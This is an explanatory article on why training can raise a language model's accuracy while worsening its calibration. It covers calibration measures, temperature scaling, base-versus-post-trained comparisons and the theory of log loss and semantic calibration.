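# How training changes a language model's accuracy and calibration in different directions

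## What accuracy and calibration measure, and how one can change without the other

A language model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. Its calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Training mostly aims to improve accuracy, and it can do so while leaving calibration unchanged or making it worse.

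The idea is older than language models. Meteorologists studied it in weather forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s under the names validity and reliability, as Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, recount. For a neural network, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

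A model can be calibrated at any level of accuracy. For example, a model that is right 30% of the time and always 30% confident is calibrated. Calibration describes a set of answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

Guo and colleagues found that accuracy can improve in image classifiers while calibration gets worse. A small network of an older design had a mean confidence close to its accuracy, while a much deeper modern network was more accurate but far too confident. During part of one deep network's training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss, a measure of the quality of its probabilities, got worse.

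### Three ways to read a model's confidence

An image classifier gives one probability per class. For a language model, researchers have to choose what to count as its confidence, and they mainly use three signals.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities a language model assigns to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the confidence is the probability of the chosen letter, usually divided by the total probability of all the permitted letters. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses this method. For a longer answer, the confidence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. That product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so many researchers use the geometric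 mean instead. These methods all require access to the token probabilities, which some commercial interfaces hide.

Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase, such as "80% sure", that the model writes when a prompt asks for it. Measuring it takes one query and requires access only to the model's text. Sampling confidence is the share of answers that agree when one asks the model the same question repeatedly. It also requires only the text, but takes many queries. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers usually count answers as agreeing if they have the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris".

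There is little reason to expect a model's answer probabilities, verbalized confidence and sampling confidence to agree. Verbalized confidence is generated text, and training can change what a model writes about its certainty without changing the probabilities behind its answers. Sampling confidence measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten of ten samples has a sampling confidence of 100%.

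Sampling also raises the question of whether a particular answer is right, which *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates from how often the model gets that problem right. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts. A confidence of 60% is then exactly correct as an estimate of the model's ability on that problem, but as a prediction about a single attempt it is off by 40 points if the attempt succeeds and by 60 if it fails.

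Studies differ on whether verbalized confidence or token-probability confidence is better calibrated. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question. Verbalized confidence was much worse calibrated than token-probability confidence for all five. For Llama-3.2-3B, the expected calibration error, explained below, was 0.625 for verbalized confidence and 0.085 for token-probability confidence. On easier benchmarks the difference was small, and neither was consistently better calibrated. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose models decide whether posts were harmful. For all six models, verbalized confidence was better calibrated, but token-probability confidence was the better guide to which decisions were wrong.

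A model's measured confidence can depend heavily on how it is elicited. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. Mean confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token-probability or verbalized confidence looked better calibrated. Verbalized confidence also depends on the format requested. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five models for their confidence in three formats (a number, a verbal label, and a choice between answering and passing). The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would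 be perfect agreement. An experiment showing that a training method makes token-probability confidence less reliable therefore doesn't establish how the method affects the confidence a model states to users.

### The measures

Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the most common measure of calibration. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, often ten or fifteen bins of equal width. Each bin b has an accuracy acc(b), a mean confidence conf(b) and a number of answers n(b). With N answers in all,

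ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over the bins.

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar per bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few answers.

ECE varies somewhat with the choice of bins. Because the formula takes absolute distances, ECE also doesn't show the direction of the error, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out. An ECE of 0.2 may mean too much confidence or too little. The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction. Pooling can also hide large differences between groups of examples. In Hu's moderation test, Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.368 overall, but 0.030 on harmful posts and 0.730 on harmless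 ones, because it flagged nearly every post.

The Brier score dates from 1950 and also comes from weather forecasting. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)², summed over the answers.

Lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability equals the true one, so no one can improve it on average by shading the number up or down. It takes in more than calibration. With the answers in bins, it splits approximately into three parts:

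Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is like ECE, except that it squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin instead of taking its absolute value. Resolution measures how much the bins' accuracies vary around the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, so it does not depend on the model's confidence.

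Resolution is closely related to discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them doesn't change it.

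### A worked example

Model A is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer 60% confidence, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

Model B, which could be model A after further training, answers 70% of the same questions correctly and is always 95% confident. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 25 points, so its ECE is 0.25. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.2725. B's accuracy is ten points higher than A's, but its ECE and Brier score are both worse. Someone who trusts B's 95% confidence would expect one error in twenty answers, but B makes six on average.

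Two more rows of the table help to distinguish the measures. The third row is model B with every 95% confidence replaced by 70%. Model C is also right on 70% of questions. On half of the questions it is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and on the other half it is 50% confident and right 50% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
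| A | 70% − 10 points = 60% | always 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 70% | always 95% | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 |
| B, relabeled | 70% | always 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| C | 70% | 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Relabeling alone gives B a better Brier score than A, so B's extra accuracy was useful even before relabeling. Relabeling does not improve B's AUROC. Relabeled B and model C have the same accuracy and ECE, but only C's confidence helps a user decide which answers to check.

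### Two traps in reading ECE

ECE can fall merely because accuracy rose. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a model that gives every answer the same confidence q. If its accuracy is a, its ECE is |a − q| and its Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). If q stays at 95% while accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, ECE drops from 0.35 to 0.25 and the Brier score from 0.3625 to 0.2725. Calibration has improved in the sense that 95% is now closer to the model's accuracy, but this is no evidence that training taught the model anything about its own errors. For an underconfident model, a gain in accuracy raises ECE instead.

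Differences in accuracy have a large effect on calibration comparisons in practice. When Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models across several benchmarks, a larger lead in accuracy tended to come with a lower ECE relative to the other model (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons). They then compared each pair only on questions that both models got right or both got wrong, which typically kept 78% of the questions. On these questions, the model that had looked better calibrated was often the worse calibrated of the two. The same check works on one model before and after training, but it drops the questions on which training changed whether the answer was correct, so it should be used alongside the ordinary comparison rather than in place of it.

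A model can reach an ECE of zero by always stating its average accuracy, but its confidence then carries no information about any particular answer. Xiao and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every question. This model is perfectly calibrated but is right a quarter of the time.

Real confidence signals come close to this. Ghosh and colleagues compared verbalized and sampling confidence on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, after adjusting both signals on separate data. Verbalized confidence had the lower ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, because it stayed near the average: in nine of the ten groups of questions it never rose above 50%. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore select the less useful signal, since verbalized confidence had half the resolution of sampling confidence and a worse Brier score, 0.171 against 0.147.

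### What rescaling can repair

In the example above, replacing 95% with 70% undid all of model B's miscalibration. The standard way to do this to a real model is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for calibrating neural networks. Before a model produces probabilities it produces a raw score, or logit, z for each option. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number T before turning the scores into probabilities:

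probability of option k = exp(z(k) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), summed over all options j.

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T of 1 changes nothing, and a T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. On a two-option question, a T of about 3.5 turns 95% into 70%. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out questions with known answers. The option with the highest logit still has the highest probability, so accuracy cannot change. On one image benchmark, temperature scaling reduced a deep network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%.

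Temperature scaling also works on language models. Hu fitted one temperature per model and cut the ECE of token-probability confidence by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decisions. Verbalized confidence has no logits, but Platt scaling can adjust it by converting the stated probability to log-odds and fitting a straight-line correction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applies this correction to several models' forecasts. The Brier scores of four models without special training for the task fell by 0.077 to 0.102, while AUROC changed by at most 0.003.

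The last two figures distinguish two kinds of damage. If training raises all confidences but keeps their order, rescaling can lower them again and repair the miscalibration. If training gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, rescaling can't separate them, because any formula that turns 95% into 70% does so for both. ECE may still fall to zero, which is the second trap described earlier. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports a Phi model whose verbalized confidence had an AUROC of only 0.600. Fitting a single temperature brought its ECE to a fairly low 0.047, but its AUROC fell by 0.017.

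*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) reports a case in which rescaling token probabilities corrected most of a model's calibration error. The starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered 57% of multiple-choice questions correctly with a mean confidence of 96%, for an ECE of 0.391. Dividing its logits by about 10.5 reduced the ECE to 0.074 on questions held out from the fitting. Its AUROC was 0.711, so its confidence was too high overall but still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Rescaling those stated confidences cannot separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The problem may be limited to stated confidence, however, since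 the same models' token probabilities separate right and wrong answers considerably better.

With two options, temperature scaling never changes how questions rank by confidence, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) states, but with more options it can. Suppose a model puts 72% on its answer to one question and 9 or 10% on each of three other options. On another question, it puts 51% on its answer and nearly all the rest on one other option. At T = 2, the first confidence drops to about 48% and the second only to about 50%, so the second question now ranks higher. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes such swaps as rare in practice, and the measured effects are small. When Sumit and colleagues rescaled two trained versions of their model, AUROC went from 0.704 to 0.699 in one and from 0.742 to 0.750 in the other.

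AUROC can also stay nearly the same while accuracy falls on the model's most confident answers, where errors matter most because users are least likely to check. Sumit and colleagues trained their model for five rounds on its own answers, and AUROC barely moved (0.711 to 0.704), but accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident fell from 87% to 80%.

A fitted temperature also becomes outdated as the model is trained further. In the same study, with reference answers replacing half of the self-written ones in each round, the temperature fitted before training gave an ECE of 0.192, while one refitted afterward gave 0.074. Anyone who relies on rescaling therefore has to refit the temperature after each further stage of training, using questions like those the model will face.

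When training worsens ECE, it is useful to check whether discrimination fell too. If AUROC did not fall and a new temperature restores ECE, the problem is easy to fix. If AUROC fell toward 0.5, the model has lost information that only more training or a different signal can supply.

### The stages of training

Most language models go through several kinds of training, roughly in the following order.

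Pretraining produces the base model by training it to predict each next token in a very large body of text. The loss is log loss, a proper scoring rule, so text prediction by itself tends to favor calibrated probabilities.

**Instruction tuning**, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues training the model on the same kind of prediction, using a much smaller set of example requests and responses. People write some of these sets, and other models generate the rest. One widely used set, Alpaca, has 52,000 pairs generated with an OpenAI model.

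**Preference training** uses judgments of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these judgments, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

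**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check whether an answer is correct. The model writes attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. In its basic form, the reward depends only on correctness, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

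**Distillation** trains a student model to imitate a teacher model, often a larger one. The student may learn from text the teacher generated. In on-policy distillation, the student instead generates its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token in them.

Developers repeat and reorder these stages, and for smaller models they can replace reinforcement learning with distillation. A released model's calibration therefore depends on several stages, and separating their effects requires measuring the model's intermediate versions.

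## Observation: released models before and after post-training

The most direct evidence comes from testing a model's base version and its finished version on the same questions. The training between the two, called post-training, can include instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

### GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, made the effect widely known. It has two reliability diagrams for part of MMLU, an exam of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007, while the post-trained model has an ECE of 0.074. Accuracy hardly changed, averaging 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the post-trained model on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams.

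OpenAI did not disclose the training data or the details of the method, and it showed no intermediate versions of the model, so outsiders could not tell which training stage had worsened calibration. It also reported no measure of discrimination, so they could not tell whether rescaling the model's confidence would have restored its calibration.

Differences between released models can be much larger than this. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96%, 93% were right. At a similar confidence, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but OpenAI has not disclosed what else changed between the two models.

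### Six pairs of open models

Some developers publish the weights of both the base and post-trained models, so anyone can repeat OpenAI's comparison. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such pairs on MMLU, using two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. They measured confidence by the probability of the answer letter.

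Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested the effect of the chat template, the markup that shows a model where the user's message ends and its reply begins. Earlier comparisons had used the template for post-trained models but not for base models, so the format alone might have caused the difference. They ran each post-trained model twice, once with the template and once with the same plain prompt as the base model.

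| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with template | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained with plain prompt | ECE, post-trained with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 − 0.024 = 0.113 | 0.137 |
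| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

With the plain prompt, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. About five-sixths of the total increase in ECE therefore occurred even when the prompt format was the same before and after post-training. The average Brier score with the plain prompt also worsened from 0.153 to 0.217, even though higher accuracy tends to improve it.

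Gemma 3 4B has a higher ECE than Qwen3 30B, and much of the difference comes from Gemma's lower accuracy. If a model is always overconfident, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, and therefore cannot exceed its error rate. Gemma's ECE of 0.42 equals its error rate of 42%, so it gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%. The same calculation gives a mean confidence of about 97% for Qwen3 30B and about 90% for Llama 3.1 70B.

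This reading assumes that the figures describe only the answer each model chose. The paper says that they cover all four options, but its Brier scores are too high for that to be true. At Gemma's accuracy, a Brier score averaged over all four options could not exceed about 0.36, and the paper reports 0.416.

Other tests of post-trained models show the same effect, including some that measure confidence by sampling. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes reliability diagrams for Llama-3.1-8B and several post-trained versions of it. The base model is well calibrated on MMLU and the post-trained versions are clearly overconfident, so the effect does not depend on a single training recipe.

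Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, so we can't tell how much of the damage to calibration a fitted temperature could repair. A repair may still be possible when a model is nearly certain of every answer, since Sumit and colleagues corrected most of the error in a model that was about as confident.

Asking the models for their confidence gave a similar result. The three methods were a percentage, a verbal label from "very low" to "very high", and P(True), which is the probability a model gives to the word "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. ECE was higher after post-training for every model and every method. With the template, the average ECE over the six models rose from 0.39 to 0.61 for percentages, from 0.34 to 0.50 for labels, and from 0.10 to 0.29 for P(True).

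These numbers can't be compared with those in the table, because here the models rated each of the four options separately. Three-quarters of the options are wrong, so a model that assigns 90% to every option gets an ECE of 0.65. The template had a less consistent effect than before, lowering ECE in 6 of the 18 combinations of model and method.

### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model is more confident in an answer that appears to be its own. They showed the model a question with one of the four options given as the answer, and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The answer was either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message. They repeated this for all four options, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers placed in its turn.

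Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn, by an average of 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for verbal labels. ECE was also higher, by 10, 18 and 26 points respectively. The effect varied widely between models. Percentages rose by 35 points for Qwen3 30B but by only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Since only one option can be right, a model's confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. When the answers came from the user, the average total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the method. When they came from the model, it was between 198% and 315%.

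The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions and an open-ended version of MMLU, with average increases in confidence of 8 to 20 points. It appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU too, where confidence rose by 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods.

This is the opposite of what one would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it had good reason to, but their experiment does not test this explanation. Some of the effect may also come from differences in the wording of the two prompts. One refers to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", and only the second begins with a statement that the question comes with an answer.

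The finding suggests that researchers could easily reduce a model's overconfidence by copying its answer into a user message before asking how confident it is. It also complicates comparisons with base models, which have no turns of their own. Asking a post-trained model about an answer in its own turn adds a source of overconfidence that the base model's test lacks.

### Tülu 3 from stage to stage

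The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 by applying SFT, then DPO, then RLVR to Llama-3.1-8B. It published the model after each stage, so outsiders can test each version. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested Llama-3.1-8B and the three Tülu 3 versions on 22,267 short factual questions from the datasets PopQA and TriviaQA.

In this study, a confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. The confident error rate is the number of these errors divided by the total number of questions. To check the automatic grading, two annotators reviewed 500 confident errors by other models in the study and confirmed 493 as real factual errors.

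The first two columns of figures below are shares of all questions. The last is calculated from them.

| Version of Tülu 3 | Confident errors | Confident right answers | Share of confident answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28% | 6.49% | 96% |
| After SFT | 1.16% | 13.25% | 92% |
| After DPO | 2.79% | 21.29% | 88% |
| After RLVR | 3.83% | 24.62% | 87% |

Confident errors became almost 14 times as common after post-training, for two reasons. The share of questions on which the model reached 95% confidence quadrupled, from about 7% to 28%, and the share of these confident answers that were wrong roughly tripled, from 4% to 13.5%. Only the higher error rate is a loss of calibration, since a model that has learned more facts should be confident more often.

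Which stage looks most harmful also depends on the measure. DPO added the most confident errors, followed by RLVR, but the share of confident answers that were wrong rose most during SFT, by about four points, then by three and a half during DPO and two during RLVR.

Huang and colleagues do not give overall accuracy for the four versions, so their results do not show whether accuracy rose as calibration fell. Their accuracy figures for other models conflict. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points in all five base and post-trained pairs in their main comparison, but it rises in a breakdown by dataset that covers most of the same models, and confident errors increase in both.

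The measure also depends on how a model phrases its answers. Tülu 3's answers were about three tokens long at every stage, which makes its versions fairly easy to compare. In another series, built on Mistral-7B, SFT appeared to reduce confident errors from 0.84% to 0.06%. But the SFT version answered in whole sentences, and uncertainty about words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average probability below the 95% threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it made slightly more confident errors than the base model, 6.62% against 6.02%.

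The chat template mattered more here than on MMLU. LLaMA-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model, 637 after post-training with the template and 108 without it. Removing the template eliminated 85% of the additional errors for LLaMA-3-8B, about two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and half for Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, which these counts do not support. The test was also imperfect because the base models' prompt included two example questions with answers, while the plain prompt for the post-trained models had none.

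Sampling the same question again would have caught few of the confident errors. The test used 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers from each of two post-trained models. Agreement among ten samples separated the errors from the right answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The original answer's token probability did better, at 0.661 and 0.723, so even above 95% the exact probability held some information about which answers were wrong.

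### Deployed models and the choice to abstain

Outsiders cannot make before-and-after comparisons for most commercial models, because the developers keep the base versions private. Outsiders can still test whether a deployed model declines to answer when it does not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses for this purpose. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models cannot use search, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

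Another model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The main measures are

Accuracy = right / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. When the benchmark came out, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to 39% of all questions and GPT-5 to 49%.

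Newer models answer many more questions correctly, but the most accurate one still seldom abstains. On the October 2026 version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate was about 69%. Aggregator sites reported a similar rate, nearly 70%, for the most accurate model in November.

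Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers in total, but it was less reliable when it answered. Leaving aside partly right answers, about 76% of its answers were right, compared with about 93% of Gemini's.

Accuracy and the hallucination rate can also rise together from one release to the next. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured an increase in accuracy from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, and an increase in the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, right and wrong answers each increased by about 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5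 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the benchmark, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%.

A model's hallucination rate can rise even as it gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right and 30% wrong, and abstains on the rest. Its hallucination rate is 50%. If its successor gets 70% right and 20% wrong, the rate rises to 67%, although the number of wrong answers has fallen by a third. A model that can answer few questions correctly can also have a low rate. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

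The benchmark measures willingness to abstain, which is related to calibration but different. Whether a model abstains depends on how confident it is and on how much confidence it requires before answering, and the prompt sets no threshold. Under the net score, an answer with probability p of being right gains 2p − 1 points on average, so a model should answer whenever p exceeds 50%.

Model A in the earlier worked example is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. It would do best to answer every question, but its hallucination rate would then be 100%, because it would never abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. An overconfident model could have a much lower rate if it answered only when it was 99% confident. Measuring calibration on these questions would also require each model's confidence in its answers.

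### What differs between two versions

A base model and its post-trained version differ in training data, objective, conversation format and often answer length. They also differ in which questions they get right. None of the comparisons above used the check that Yang and colleagues proposed, which keeps only questions that both versions got right or both got wrong. Successive commercial releases may also have different base models.

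Tülu 3's intermediate versions narrow the possible causes but don't isolate one. Each stage changed both the data and the objective, so the increase in confident errors during SFT might come from that stage's roughly 940,000 examples rather than from supervised training itself. The stages also ran in sequence, so RLVR began with a model that SFT and DPO had already made more confident. It might have had a larger or smaller effect on the base model. Separating these influences requires training several copies of the same model with only one thing changed between them.

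## Theory: what each training objective asks of a model's probabilities

Part of the pattern in released models can be derived mathematically, by working out which probabilities would score best under each kind of training. A model trained to predict text scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the text. If it is instead rewarded for each right answer, it scores best by putting all the probability on the answer most likely to be right, even when that answer is doubtful.

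### Why predicting text favors calibration

A base model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit of this loss is the nat. If an event happens with frequency q and the model gives it probability p, the average log loss is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

This is lowest when p equals q, which is what makes log loss a proper scoring rule.

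If a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on each of a group of questions, but only 60% of those answers are right, its average loss is 0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204 = 0.696 nats per question. Assigning them 60% instead would reduce the loss by about 0.023 nats per question, to 0.673. The model can achieve this by lowering its probability on all of these answers, without learning which ones are wrong.

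Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They multiply every response probability above a certain threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, the slope of the loss equals the total probability the model gives to these responses minus how often they occur. In the example above, the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so lowering s reduces the loss. The loss is lowest when s is about 0.64, which turns 70% into 60%. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so the probability and the frequency must match. This is a weaker condition than an ECE of zero, because it compares totals at only one threshold.

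### From tokens to meanings

Log loss applies to exact strings, but users care about what an answer means. The Apple study *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) works out when calibration should also hold for meanings.

Sampling confidence is the share of samples in the largest group of answers with the same meaning. The model counts as right if that group's answer is right. It is semantically calibrated if its sampling confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the largest group's answer should be right on 70% of the questions where that group holds 70% of the samples.

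Their main theorem concerns a simple kind of adjustment. For each confidence level c, one picks a number τ between −1 and 1, multiplies the probability of every string in the largest group by e^τ, and rescales the total to 1. If the largest group is right on a share a of the questions with confidence c, the adjustment changes the average loss on those questions by

−aτ + ln(1 − c + c × e^τ).

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a, so a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss whenever confidence and accuracy differ. If they are equal, no adjustment helps, because the expression curves upward everywhere. In the 70% example, the best τ is −0.44, which lowers the loss by 0.023 nats, as before.

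A model is therefore semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, a condition Nakkiran and colleagues call local loss optimality. They proved this equivalence for any model, set of questions and way of grouping answers. They also proved that a model that nearly meets one condition nearly meets the other.

The theorem does not show that pretraining produces such a model. Nakkiran and colleagues instead assume that a pretrained model will already have made any easily learned adjustment that lowers its loss. They cite a partial proof by Błasiok and colleagues, but it concerns the best model in a slightly larger family of networks, and training may not find that model.

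It is also hard to say which adjustments are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it cannot directly lower the probability of a group of whole answers. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, begins its reply with "Canberra" 50% of the time, "It's" 40% and "Sydney" 10%. It follows "It's" with "Canberra" half the time, so its total confidence in Canberra is 70%. To lower this to 60% by the adjustment above, it must begin with "Canberra" about 43% of the time, "It's" 44% and "Sydney" 13%, and must follow "It's" with "Canberra" 39% of the time. To calculate these probabilities, the model needs some internal estimate, before the first token, of how likely each opening is to end in Canberra.

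Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from the original ones and these estimates. This shows that a model could easily represent the adjustment, but not that it would learn it in training. They conjecture that a base model is semantically calibrated on questions for which it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing, even if it does not know which answer is right.

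### Tests of the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions from the conjecture. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning and preference training can break this calibration, because they do not minimize log loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, can also break it, because the model often cannot predict its answer before reasoning.

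They tested models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, including Qwen, Mistral and Llama, in more than 650 evaluations. The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K, with grade-school problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2, with mostly competition-level problems) and two factual datasets (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Each model answered every question 50 times in each of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, and a chain of thought.

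Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Earlier studies had found that larger base models are better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that trend may not extend to open-ended answers.

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of each training stage. The base model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained with DPO was clearly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, since supervised fine-tuning minimizes log loss and DPO does not, but the comparison covers only one series of models.

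Chain of thought made base models underconfident on mathematics. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often appeared in only a modest share of the 50 samples. Post-trained models that used chain of thought were also underconfident on the grade-school problems, but overconfident on the competition problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. They trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone, using GSM8K and each of the three answer styles. Calibration was better where the add-on learned this task well, which is consistent with the conjecture. Part of this correlation may reflect other differences between direct answers and chain of thought.

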